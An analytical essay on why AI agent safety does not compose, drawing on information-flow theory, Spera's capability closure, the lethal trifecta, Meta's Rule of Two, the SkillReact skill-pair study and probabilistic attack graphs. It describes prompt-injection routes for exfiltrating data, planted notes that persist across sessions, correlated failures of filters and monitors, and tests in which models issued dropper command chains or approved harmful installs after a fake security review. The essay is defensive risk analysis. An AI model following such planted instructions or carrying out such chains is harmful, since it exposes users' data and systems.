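A property is compositional if the whole has it whenever every part does. Being lead-free is compositional, because a machine built only from lead-free parts contains no lead. Weighing less than a kilogram is not, because two 600-gram parts make a 1.2-kilogram machine. If safety were compositional, engineers could test each model, tool and agent once and then combine them freely.

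### Two secure systems that leak once connected

Computer scientists encountered this problem in the 1980s while designing systems to hold both secret and public information. *Romulus, A Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) describes a strict security property called non-interference, which Goguen and Meseguer had defined. A system has this property if deleting the secret inputs from any sequence of inputs never changes the public outputs. Someone who sees only the public outputs therefore learns nothing about the secrets.

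This definition works only for deterministic systems, whose inputs determine their outputs. Researchers generalised it to other systems by requiring that nothing a public user observes can rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs. In the late 1980s, Daryl McCullough showed that systems can lose this kind of security when they are connected, as *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) recounts. The Romulus report, which McCullough also worked on, gives a small example.

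System A receives secret messages and sends its own at unpredictable moments. Eventually it sends a public "stop" signal, then publicly reports whether the number of secret messages sent and received before the signal was odd or even. Either report is possible whatever A received, because after any secret message arrives, A may send one of its own, which changes the count from odd to even or back. The report therefore doesn't leak what A received. System B works the same way, except that it receives the "stop" signal instead of sending it.

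If an engineer connects A and B so that each sends its secret messages to the other, and A's "stop" also stops B, every message between them adds one to both counts. If no secret message comes from outside, A and B must make the same announcement. So if one announces "odd" and the other "even", a public user knows that at least one secret message came from outside. Each system's own messages hid its count when it ran alone, but now both systems count those messages, so comparing the announcements cancels them out.

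McCullough proposed a stricter property called restrictiveness, which requires that a secret input not change anything in the system's state that can affect its later public behaviour. Systems A and B are not restrictive because every secret input changes the count. Brackin and colleagues prove that connecting two restrictive systems always produces a restrictive system. For the deterministic systems that Goguen and Meseguer considered, restrictiveness and non-interference are the same, so the problem with connecting systems comes from the generalised version of non-interference.

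A security property can therefore survive composition if it is strict enough. How the systems are connected also matters. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that non-interference survives composition when there is no feedback, meaning that nothing a system sends can return to it. They also found a way to connect systems with feedback while preserving the property. Agents have feedback by design, since every tool's result returns to the model.

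Ordinary programming tools do not solve this problem. Several enforce a weaker form of non-interference, and Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that two programs that each satisfy it can be insecure when they run in parallel.

### Spera's theorem

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, asks the same question about what agents are able to do. His model consists of capabilities and rules, where a rule (S, T) means that an agent with every capability in the set S also gains those in the set T. Together they form a directed hypergraph, a graph in which an arrow can start from several nodes at once instead of only one.

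The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything that follows from A under the rules. To compute it, start with A, add the results of every rule whose conditions are all present, and repeat until nothing new appears:

C₀ = A

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ {all capabilities in T, for every rule (S, T) with S ⊆ Cᵢ}

Spera's illustration is an agent that books a trip to Paris. It starts with two capabilities and reaches twelve in five rounds:

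| Round | New capabilities | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Understand the request, look up the user's profile | |
| 1 | Search flights, search hotels, check visa rules | Understanding the request |
| 2 | Find the best price | The profile and both searches |
| 3 | Book a flight, book a hotel | The best price, and for the flight also the visa check |
| 4 | Issue an itinerary, quote insurance, suggest activities | Both bookings for the itinerary, the flight for insurance, the hotel for activities |
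| 5 | Offer a discounted bundle | Both bookings and the insurance |

Let F be the set of forbidden capabilities. A set A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing in F. Spera's theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. His smallest example has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which only f is forbidden, and one rule, ({u₁, u₂}, {f}):

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe.
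- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

For example, u₁ might be the ability to read staff records, u₂ the ability to send mail to outside addresses, and f the ability to send staff records out of the company. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ does not have f, but two agents with one each have it when they work together.

If every arrow in a graph starts from a single capability, two agents can't reach anything together that neither could reach alone, because whatever they reach traces back along one chain to a capability that one of them held. An engineer who draws u₁, u₂ and f with such arrows can either draw no arrow to f, which hides the danger, or draw one from u₁ alone, which marks a safe agent as unsafe. Spera acknowledges that the engineer could add a node meaning "both u₁ and u₂".

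Spera writes in his abstract that he gives the first formal proof, to his knowledge, that safety is non-compositional when capabilities have joint conditions. He later concedes that the failure of safe sets to combine "is not a new mathematical observation", and that security researchers have studied how capabilities combine for decades. He presents the application to agents as his contribution, and does not cite McCullough. He also has a commercial interest, since he works for Minerva CQ and, according to a footnote, a provisional patent covers the methods.

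The theorem treats two agents as if they pooled everything they can do, but agents that never exchange data do not combine in this way. The leak in McCullough's example depends on which outputs go where, and Spera's basic model does not represent those connections. An analyst can fix this by adding "the agents can exchange data" as a third condition in the rule. This also shows the engineer that blocking the exchange would break the chain.

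### How hard it is to check a combination

Computing a closure is fast, taking time proportional to n + mk for n capabilities, m rules and at most k conditions per rule. An engineer can check whether a group of agents is safe by pooling their capabilities and computing one closure. The problem is P-complete, so computers can solve it efficiently, but using many processors probably wouldn't speed it up dramatically.

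Removing a capability from a safe set of capabilities never makes it unsafe. An auditor can therefore describe every danger by listing the minimal unsafe sets, which become safe if they lose any one capability. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities contain a set on the list. But the list can be very long, for the same reason that a compact attack graph can contain an enormous number of paths.

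We can check efficiently whether a given set B belongs on the list by computing the closure of B, then computing it again with each capability removed in turn. This takes |B| + 1 fast computations. Spera also claims that this problem is coNP-complete. No coNP-complete problem has an efficient solution unless P = NP, so the claim would imply that P = NP, which almost no one believes. Producing the whole list can still be hard.

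His theorem that gaining capabilities has diminishing returns also fails. From it, he concludes that an agent that always picks the capability with the largest immediate gain will do at least 63% as well as possible. But in the three-capability example, adding u₂ to an empty set gains one capability, while adding it to u₁ gains two. Because the returns increase, u₂ looks harmless when someone reviews it by itself. The main theorem does not depend on either mistake.

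### Joint conditions in 900 records

Spera analysed 900 records of agents using tools, taken from the public benchmarks ToolBench and TaskBench, and found at least one joint condition in 42.6% of them. The share was 47.4% for ToolBench and 36.5% for TaskBench.

TaskBench includes labels showing which steps depend on which. For ToolBench, a program inferred the dependencies, and two people who labelled a tenth of the records by hand mostly agreed with each other. Spera plans to repeat the count on two more benchmarks, which his results table still lists as "pending". His second paper describes the 42.6% as a share of sessions in a telecoms deployment, which does not match his first paper's account.

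Most joint conditions are harmless. For example, finding the best price for a trip requires results from both the flight search and the hotel search. The figure is evidence that simple arrows don't accurately describe a lot of ordinary tool use, but it doesn't measure how often agents could combine to cause harm.

### The same theorem in Datalog

The closure procedure closely resembles the way MulVAL, the attack-graph program, derives its conclusions. Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, proves that the resemblance is exact. His framework is equivalent to propositional Datalog, a version of the language without variables. The rule in the smallest example becomes

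has(f) :- has(u₁), has(u₂)

and the closure of a set is everything that Datalog derives from it. The translation works in both directions, so neither system can express anything that the other cannot. The theorem then takes one line. From has(u₁) alone, Datalog does not derive has(f), and the same is true of has(u₂), but from both facts together it does.

MulVAL's rules contain variables, but in a system with a fixed number of users, files and machines, someone could replace each rule with copies that have the names filled in, and the result would be propositional. MulVAL's rules could therefore already express the joint conditions that simple pairwise graphs miss. Each rule node in its graphs serves as the "both u₁ and u₂" node that Spera's engineer would have to add by hand. Spera's theorem is a good reason to distrust reviews of single components, but it is not a reason for MulVAL users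 to switch.

Database researchers have long had methods for updating a set of conclusions when one fact or rule changes. Because of the equivalence, these methods also apply to agents that gain or lose tools.

Propositional Datalog cannot represent an addition that makes a system safer, because adding a fact never removes a conclusion. An analyst who wants to include an approval step therefore has to record the absence of approval as a fact, as ATAG does for missing safeguards.

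### The lethal trifecta

Few developers will write out a full set of rules for their agents. It is easier to remember one dangerous combination, and Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that should not occur together:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry data out.

An agent with all three capabilities in the trifecta can read an attacker's instructions, collect the private data and send it away. In Spera's terms, the trifecta is a minimal unsafe set for data theft, because removing any one capability stops the theft.

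Willison's main worry is about users who combine tools from different suppliers, which the Model Context Protocol encourages. Vendors have usually fixed attacks of this kind by blocking the route through which data could leave their own product, but no vendor can do that for a user's own combination of tools. A single tool can also make such an attack possible. GitHub's official MCP server could read both private code and public bug reports, which anyone can write, and it could publish changes where outsiders would see them.

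External communication is easy to overlook. Willison counts loading an image, or offering the user a link to click, as a way to send data out. EchoLeak used an image address to do this, and a list of Copilot's tools would not have included one for sending data to outsiders.

Willison does not think filters for planted instructions solve the problem. Vendors advertise that their products catch 95% of attacks, but he calls that "very much a failing grade" in web security, where an attacker can keep trying. He advises users to avoid the combination altogether. This is sound advice, but following it means giving up useful features. A mail assistant has the first two capabilities as soon as it opens the inbox, and answering mail, which most people want it to do, adds the third.

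### The Agents Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only the theft of data, as Willison pointed out in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). An agent that deletes files on a stranger's instructions has sent nothing anywhere. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third condition to include such actions. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
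- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. A person should approve its actions, or some other reliable check should. Meta gives examples of what each permitted pair would require:

| Permitted pair | Limit on a mail assistant | Limit on another agent |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | A travel assistant asks before booking and opens only addresses that come from trusted sources |
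| A and C | It has no access to private data | A research assistant browses in an isolated browser without logged-in accounts |
| B and C | It reads mail only from trusted senders | A coding agent inside a company filters everything it reads by author |

Petra's request to look up a delivery date shows the drawback of each pair. With only A and B, she would have to approve opening the supplier's link. With only A and C, the assistant could not search her mailbox. With only B and C, she would have to vouch for both the supplier's email and the delivery page.

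An agent may change pairs during a session. For instance, it can research something on the internet and then have its outside communication switched off before it opens internal systems. Communication has to stay off because the text from the internet is still in the agent's context.

Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the worst results of prompt injection and warns that it is not sufficient protection. People may approve requests without reading them, and an agent with only two of the properties can still be tricked into giving a false answer. Willison welcomed the rule at first but later added an objection to his post. Meta's diagram had labelled the combination of untrusted input (A) and the power to change things (C) "safe", but that combination can do harm without any private data.

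The agent that sorted Cline's bug reports, for example, had few permissions on GitHub, so its maintainers might well have classed it as A and C. But it shared a build cache with the publishing job, which gave it access to a sensitive system that didn't look sensitive.

The Rule of Two can also fail when sessions are combined, because it applies to one session at a time. Suppose an agent with A and B reads a stranger's web page and saves a note. The next day, an agent with B and C reads the note, treats it as the company's own, and acts on it. Each session satisfies the rule, but together they have all three properties. Filtering by author would catch this only if the note recorded that its content came from a stranger.

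### SkillReact: 211,575 pairs of skills

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a system called SkillReact to measure how often ordinary users would create such combinations. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that gives an agent a new ability. The researchers took the skills they studied from ClawHub, a public registry for the OpenClaw agent. They assumed that all the skills a user installs share one agent with no barriers between them, so the agent has every capability that any of the skills provides.

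They tried to download all 5,128 skills listed and obtained 1,520. Most of the recorded failures had technical causes unrelated to what the skills do. A scanner then searched each skill's code and documentation for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files or starting programs, and compared the results with ten forbidden combinations. Taken individually, 869 of the skills (57.2%) matched a forbidden combination, and the other 651 passed.

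Those 651 skills form 651 × 650 / 2 = 211,575 pairs. In 47,075 of them, or 22.25%, the two skills together matched a forbidden combination that neither matched alone. Many pairs matched more than one, giving 78,878 hits in all:

| Forbidden combination | Capabilities it needs | Pairs flagged | Judged real, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Read files, send over the network | 33,708 | 2 |
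| Environment exfiltration | Read environment settings, send over the network | 17,808 | 5 |
| Credential theft | Access credentials, send over the network | 13,568 | 5 |
| Lethal trifecta | Access credentials, read files, send over the network | 6,996 | 5 |
| System reconnaissance | Collect system information, send over the network | 2,968 | 3 |
| Privilege escalation | Read environment settings, start programs | 1,176 | 9 |
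| Persistent backdoor | Write files, start programs | 1,022 | 5 |
| Dropper | Make outbound connections, write files, start programs | 797 | 2 |
| Lateral movement | Access credentials, make outbound connections, start programs | 779 | 2 |
| Reverse shell | Accept network connections, start programs | 56 | 1 |

The last column comes from an audit of 200 hits, 20 for each combination. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 assessed every hit, then a person reviewed their verdicts and made the final decision. A hit counted as real if both skills actually had the capabilities and the harm was plausible. The reviewer accepted 39 of the 200. After weighting each combination by how often it occurs, Wang and colleagues estimate that 18.2% of all hits are real (95% confidence interval: 11.3% to 27.4%).

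That would mean about 14,400 real hits. The share of pairs that are truly risky must be lower than 22.25%, but it's harder to estimate because one pair can account for several hits. The researchers' best guess is 4.05%, which assumes that a pair's hits are either all real or all false. If their estimate of real hits is right, the share is at most 6.78%.

Much of the error comes from the scanner, which also reacts to documentation. It can flag a sentence such as "no API keys needed" as access to credentials. On a sample of 50 skills, the researchers compared the scanner's labels with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, using a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.50 for sending data over the network but 0.03 for reading files, which is half of the most common combination. In line with these scores, only two of the 20 audited hits for data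 exfiltration were real.

Only one person did the audit, and that person saw the models' verdicts first. The auditor never overruled the two models on the 159 hits where they agreed. The models may have been right every time, or the auditor may have relied on their verdicts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and call for a second auditor who works without seeing the verdicts.

They also propose a check that runs whenever a user installs a skill. It takes less than a millisecond and covers the whole installed set, so it can also catch combinations that need three skills. But with the present scanner, it would give too many false warnings. Ten skills picked at random from the 651 form 45 pairs, and the scanner would flag about ten of those pairs on average. Going by the 4.05% estimate, about two of the flagged pairs would be real risks, and users who see that many false warnings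 tend to stop reading them.

### What the models did

A risky pair matters only if an agent uses it to do harm. Wang and colleagues tested whether agents would, mainly with droppers, programs that download another program and run it. They gave models the text of two skills that together matched the dropper combination, then directly asked them to download a program and run it. They counted the commands the models issued, whether or not those commands ran.

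Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in all 39 trials of the main test, which used 13 pairs that shared one popular note-taking skill. It issued the full chain in 36 trials and only the download in the other three. A later test used three of the pairs, with nine trials per model:

| Model | Full chain | Partial | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
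| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Flash | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 1 | 1 | 7 |

The Claude models had working tools, while the other six could only reply in text, so the two groups are not directly comparable. Within each group, models given the same request and skills ranged from full cooperation to almost complete refusal.

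Even the same model behaved very differently depending on the setting. Sonnet 4.6 attempted a forbidden action in 10 of 27 earlier trials that used abstract descriptions of capabilities, but in none of 80 trials with real skills. Haiku 4.5 made an attempt in only four of the earlier trials.

These were direct requests from the user. When the researchers hid the instructions in other content, the models made no forbidden attempt in 27 trials with abstract descriptions or in 17 trials with text planted in a file. The experiment therefore does not show an outsider exploiting a pair of skills, though the samples are small and the planted instructions may have been weak.

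A control experiment tested whether the pair of skills made any difference. The researchers sent the same dropper request to the six non-Claude models and changed only the installed skills, with 18 trials for each arrangement. The models complied most often when no skills were installed:

| Installed skills | Complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| The note-taking skill only | 12 of 18 |
| Its partner only | 11 of 18 |
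| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 |
| The dropper pair | 11 of 18 |

The risky pair was no worse than an unrelated pair, and both were better than no pair at all. Perhaps the extra text made the models more careful or distracted them from the request. We can't tell which from this experiment, and nobody has run the same control on Haiku.

### Reachable actions and chosen actions

Wang and colleagues conclude that the installed skills determine which actions an agent can reach, while the model determines which of them it takes. The control supports the second claim. Adding a capability never shrinks the closure, yet the models complied less when the researchers added skills. An analysis of reachable actions could not have predicted this drop, because it does not account for what the model tends to do.

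In the tests with Claude, the agent had a command-line tool whatever skills were installed. A command line can already download a file and run it, so the dropper was possible before anyone added a skill. A skill's documentation may suggest an action or explain how to do it, but whether the action is possible depends on the tools and permissions that the agent's software grants. Checking pairs of skills is most useful where that software limits each skill to its own permissions, because an unrestricted command line already allows almost every forbidden combination.

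This is also why a model's refusal is weaker protection than a missing capability. Sonnet refused the dropper all nine times, but if a developer had replaced it with Haiku to save money, the agent would have complied every time, with the same tools and the same closure. If the agent's software had no way to run a downloaded file, the choice of model would not have mattered for this attack.

Developers can rarely remove every reachable harm, though, because agents need the same capabilities to do their jobs. Petra's assistant, for example, has to read strangers' mail and open links. A closure shows that a stranger could use the assistant to get the staff records, but not whether the model would follow the instructions in one planted email in ten or one in ten thousand.

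## Estimating the probability of an attack path

An attack graph of Petra's mail assistant shows that a stranger could get her company's staff records. The company also wants to know how likely this is, and whether to deal with it before the other problems on its list. Researchers have attached probabilities to attack graphs for computer networks since at least 2008, and some now do the same for agents. The arithmetic is simple, but good numbers for it are hard to find, mostly because attackers choose their inputs and try again when they fail.

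### Multiplying along a path

Wang, Islam and colleagues, in *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric*, give each exploit e two scores. The individual score p(e) is the probability that an attacker can and will carry out e once everything it requires is in place. The cumulative score P(e) is the probability that an attacker gets that far and succeeds. They calculate the cumulative scores with two rules:

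- If an exploit e requires conditions c₁ and c₂, then P(e) = P(c₁) × P(c₂) × p(e).
- If either of two exploits, e₁ and e₂, produces condition c, then P(c) = P(e₁) + P(e₂) − P(e₁) × P(e₂).

The subtraction in the second rule avoids counting twice the attackers who could succeed both ways.

Their example network has a file server and a database server. An attacker can get into the file server in two ways. The first takes two steps with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, so it succeeds with probability 0.72. The second is a single difficult exploit with a probability of 0.1. The chance that at least one works is 0.72 + 0.1 − 0.072 = 0.748, where 0.072 is the chance that both work. Repeating this kind of calculation through the rest of the graph gives a probability of 0.087 that the attacker gains full control of the database server. The administrator then has one number for the database instead of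 eight for the separate exploits.

Some attack graphs contain loops, which let an attacker reach the same point repeatedly. Wang and colleagues count each attacker only the first time they reach a point. An agent's graph will often need this rule, because every tool result goes back to the model.

They also assume that exploits are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at another. This is doubtful in their own example, where three of the eight exploits use the same weakness in a file-transfer service and three use the same remote login. If an attacker who can do each of these once can do it everywhere, the route through the file server adds no chance of success beyond that of the direct route, and the estimated probability falls from 0.087 to 0.072.

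Dependence can also make the true probability higher than the calculated one. As *FASHION* (2019) points out, paths in an attack graph often overlap, so the prerequisites of an exploit may depend on the same earlier step. Suppose an analyst lists two prerequisites for stealing the staff records: the stranger must get Petra's assistant to read the internal page, and must get it to send a request to an outside address. If the model follows planted instructions 10% of the time and everything else always works, each prerequisite has a probability of 10%, and multiplying them gives 1%. But one successful injection can achieve both, so the correct probability is 10%.

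### Where the numbers come from

In *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Singhal and Ou (2011) take many of their probabilities from CVSS, the severity scale for software flaws. CVSS rates an attack's complexity as high, medium or low, and they convert these ratings to probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. In one example, an attacker has to break into a web server (0.2) to reach a database (0.6), so the probability of compromising the database is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. For human behaviour, they suggest asking the network's administrator, and one example uses 0.8 for the chance that a careless employee visits a malicious website.

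These probabilities are judgements, and some are based on CVSS scores. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) acknowledges that these scores estimate a flaw's impact rather than the probability that someone will exploit it, and that researchers use them for lack of anything better. It recommends using only the part of the score that covers how easy the flaw is to exploit.

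The estimated probability can depend heavily on which score is used. Singhal and Ou describe an old flaw in an antivirus program. To exploit it, an attacker needed access to the machine and had to wait for another user to scan a folder with an extremely long path. The flaw scores 10.0 for impact, 1.9 for exploitability and 6.2 overall. Dividing the overall score by ten gives this awkward attack a probability of 62%, while dividing the exploitability score by ten gives 19%.

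Newer work has the same difficulty. *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026) still derives its probabilities partly from vulnerability metrics, but many of the pre-2016 flaws in its scenario have no CVSS version 3 score.

### ATAG's risk scores

For weaknesses in language models, analysts can use attack success rates, which researchers have at least measured. Gandhi and colleagues use them in ATAG, their attack-graph program for agents, to calculate a score for each agent and each path.

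An agent's score is the number of its interactions with other agents multiplied by the attack success rate for its model. The number of interactions is a crude proxy for the damage a compromised agent could do. An agent with five interactions and an attack success rate of 64% scores 5 × 0.64 = 3.2, so the score is not a probability. With the same model, an agent whose only interaction is with the agent that makes payments would score lower than one that has five interactions with agents that check the weather.

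ATAG scores a path by multiplying the scores of everything a rule requires. When several rules lead to the same goal, it takes the highest score instead of combining them as Wang and colleagues do. With two routes at 0.5 each, ATAG's method gives 0.5 and theirs gives 0.75. The true value could be anything from 0.5, if the two routes always succeed or fail together, to 1, if each works exactly when the other fails. Taking the highest score is a sensible way to find the riskiest path, but a developer who closed one of two equally risky routes would see no change in the goal's score.

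Gandhi and colleagues did not test whether these scores match how often attacks succeed. The success rates come from particular tests of particular models, and a model may do better or worse in a different application. Multiplying the rates is also doubtful when every agent runs on the same model, as in both of ATAG's case studies. If half of all attacks succeed against each of three agents, the product is 12.5%. But if the wording that works on one agent also works on the other two, the path succeeds 50% of the time.

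### Safeguards that miss the same attacks

Multiplication can be dangerously reassuring when an engineer applies it to defences. Suppose a filter misses 10% of planted instructions, and a monitor that reviews the agent's actions also misses 10%. The chance that an attack gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the filter missed).

If a filter and a monitor each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, an attack has a 1% chance of getting past both. If the monitor misses half of the attacks that get past the filter, the chance is 5%. If it misses all of them, the chance is 10%, so the monitor adds no protection.

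Testing the filter and the monitor separately cannot distinguish these cases, because all three are consistent with a 10% miss rate for each. To tell them apart, an engineer has to test the monitor on the attacks that got past the filter. Two safeguards built on the same language model are especially likely to miss the same attacks. A filter and a firewall rule that blocks internal addresses probably fail for different reasons, so multiplying their miss rates is easier to justify.

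### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1% and n = 100, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker can easily send a hundred emails, so a 1% success rate per email is little reassurance to Petra.

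Real attempts are rarely independent. If the outcome depends only on the wording, sending the same email a hundred times is no better than sending it once. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts.

Results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 show how far the formula can overestimate the success of repeated attacks. According to VentureBeat's report on the model's February 2026 system card, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 86% after ten attempts and almost 100% after 200. The actual rate after 200 was 78.6%, presumably because some test cases were much harder than others and all 200 attempts on them failed. Extra safeguards reduced that rate to 57.1%.

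In a restricted coding environment, the same model without extra safeguards resisted all 200 attempts. But even if those attempts were independent, a model with a true failure rate of 1.5% would resist all 200 about 5% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is low, but not that it is zero.

### Success rates for 2026 models

Later models have resisted attacks better. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for attacks on coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The attackers changed their approach in response to the defence and had 200 attempts per scenario.

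Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI security, worked with the UK AI Security Institute on a benchmark of 19 scenarios. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the results, gives a rate of 0.1% for Claude Mythos Preview on the first attempt. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 later had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

| Model | Task or test | Attempts | Adaptive attacker | Success rate |
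|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | Not specified | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | Not specified | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | Not specified | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | Not specified | 57.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | Not specified | 0.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Gray Swan benchmark | 100 | Not specified | Near zero |
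| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 per scenario | Yes | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | Yes | 0.41% |

The rows come from different tests, so they do not show a trend from top to bottom. The risk a percentage implies also depends on what it counts. If 0.41% is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success. If it is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model is far safer.

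The probability also depends on how the attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content. Petra's company should use the rate for tools and outside content, since her assistant reads strangers' emails.

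These figures can go out of date within months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 came out in September, less than three months after the summary of Fable 5's results.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

OpenAI evaluated the earlier GPT-5.2 with "known prompt injection attacks". A fixed set like this is useful for comparing versions of a model on the same test, but the results probably understate the risk. Developers have had time to prepare for attacks that worked on earlier systems, whereas a real attacker can look for one that still works.

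In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defence. They found these attacks through automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The original evaluations had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that work by changing the prompt had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but let through more than 95% of the adapted ones. An analyst who put 1% into an attack graph for one of these defences would have underestimated the success rate of adapted attacks by a factor of about 95, and the error would have affected every path that used the number.

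The researchers warn against comparing the 12 results, because the tests differed. They also deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some cases, access to the model's internals. The success rates therefore apply to a determined expert, and a casual scammer would probably succeed less often.

This weakness in testing is widespread. In their survey of prompt injection, Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 papers on attacks used automated search, while evaluations of defences still relied mainly on handwritten templates. They warn of a "false sense of security". Some developers now test more widely. Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 5 using outside testers, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding working attacks.

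### Activation and harm

A success rate for prompt injection covers only one step of a path. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, estimate risk for whole paths through an agent's skills. For a path π and a task h, they define

r(π, h) = a(π, h) × q(π, h),

where a is the probability that the agent follows the path and q is the probability that following it leads to harm. An agent that uses a dangerous pair of skills once in a hundred tasks (a = 0.01), and does harm half of those times (q = 0.5), has a path risk of 0.5%. Unlike the formulas that multiply separate failure rates, this one needs no assumption of independence, because q already depends on the agent having followed the path.

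Three experiments used simulated tools. In the first, one skill finds a target, such as a file or a device, and another can act on it. A trial counts as a success for the attacker only if the agent acts on the target that the first skill found. Across nine models and 150 cases, the success rate was 0% with only the finding skill, 1.4% with only the acting skill, and 33.6% with both. The single-skill rates are low partly because the definition of success requires both steps. The differences between models are more informative. With both skills and neutral instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 never completed the harmful chain, while DeepSeek-V4 completed it in 91.5% of trials.

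When the instructions explicitly told the agent to use both skills, the average success rate rose only slightly, to 35.9%. This suggests that models that do not refuse to carry out the chain usually put it together without help. But Xie and colleagues report only the overall success rate, not separate values for a and q.

The second experiment shows how one safeguard can weaken another. Xie and colleagues asked five models to install something harmful, in 401 trials per model. Without a prior review, the models installed it 1.1% of the time on average. When a skill that appeared to do security reviews had endorsed the installation, the average was 83.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most cautious at 25.2%, and the other four were all above 96%. Because a mistaken review removed most of the models' caution, multiplying the failure rates of the two safeguards as if they were independent would underestimate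 the probability that both fail.

In the third experiment, ten models decided whether to approve risky requests. They approved 15.7% after reading unrelated material, 27.0% after reading an ordinary description of a related task, and 34.0% after a skill gave favourable advice that was explicitly not an authorisation. Well over half of the increase occurred with the task description alone, so the result reflects how context affects a model as much as how skills combine. The effect varied by model, and GPT-5.4 approved slightly fewer requests after reading the advice than after reading unrelated material.

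Xie and colleagues then consider what happens as paths get longer. If there are N possible paths of a given length, with an average risk of r̄, they approximate the chance that at least one causes harm as

R = 1 − (1 − r̄)ᴺ.

N can grow quickly as sequences get longer. With ten skills and no repeats, there are 90 ordered sequences of two skills, 720 of three and 5,040 of four. If each sequence had a risk of one in 10,000, the formula would give about 0.9%, 7% and 40%, respectively.

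They present this as a way of accounting for risk, not as a claim that real failures are independent. The caveat matters because taking one path can rule out others. If an agent follows exactly one path for each task, the activation probabilities of all the paths add up to 1. Adding thousands of paths then divides the same total among more paths, and the overall risk can't exceed the highest q of any path. The number of paths is a better guide to how much a reviewer has to check than to how often something will go wrong.

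### Chains in CVSS and OWASP's scoring system

Even when an analyst scores a known chain as one attack with CVSS, the score does not record the steps or their probabilities. Microsoft's score of 6.5 for SearchLeak, for example, does not show that the attacker needed all three flaws.

Analysts cannot easily work out how flaws combine from separate database entries. *Gotta Catch 'em All* (2023), a paper on combining CVSS scores, notes that existing databases do not directly show how flaws relate, and that it is not always obvious whether an attacker can chain two of them.

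OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has a separate scoring system for AI vulnerabilities that adds features of the agent, such as its autonomy and use of tools, to a CVSS score. This helps because a flaw in a web tool matters more when a model that reads strangers' emails chooses which web addresses the tool opens. But a higher score for that flaw still doesn't show which other flaw an attacker would need. To represent a chain of flaws, a scoring system would have to include the links between them, which would make it an attack graph.

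### Comparing repairs

Probabilities in an attack graph are most useful for comparing repairs. In their largest example, Singhal and Ou consider a company with a web server, employees' workstations and a database. They calculate the probability that an attacker compromises each one:

| Repair | Database | Web server | Workstations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Patch the web server | 0.43 | 0 | 0.74 |
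| Patch the database | 0 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Patch the workstations | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0 |
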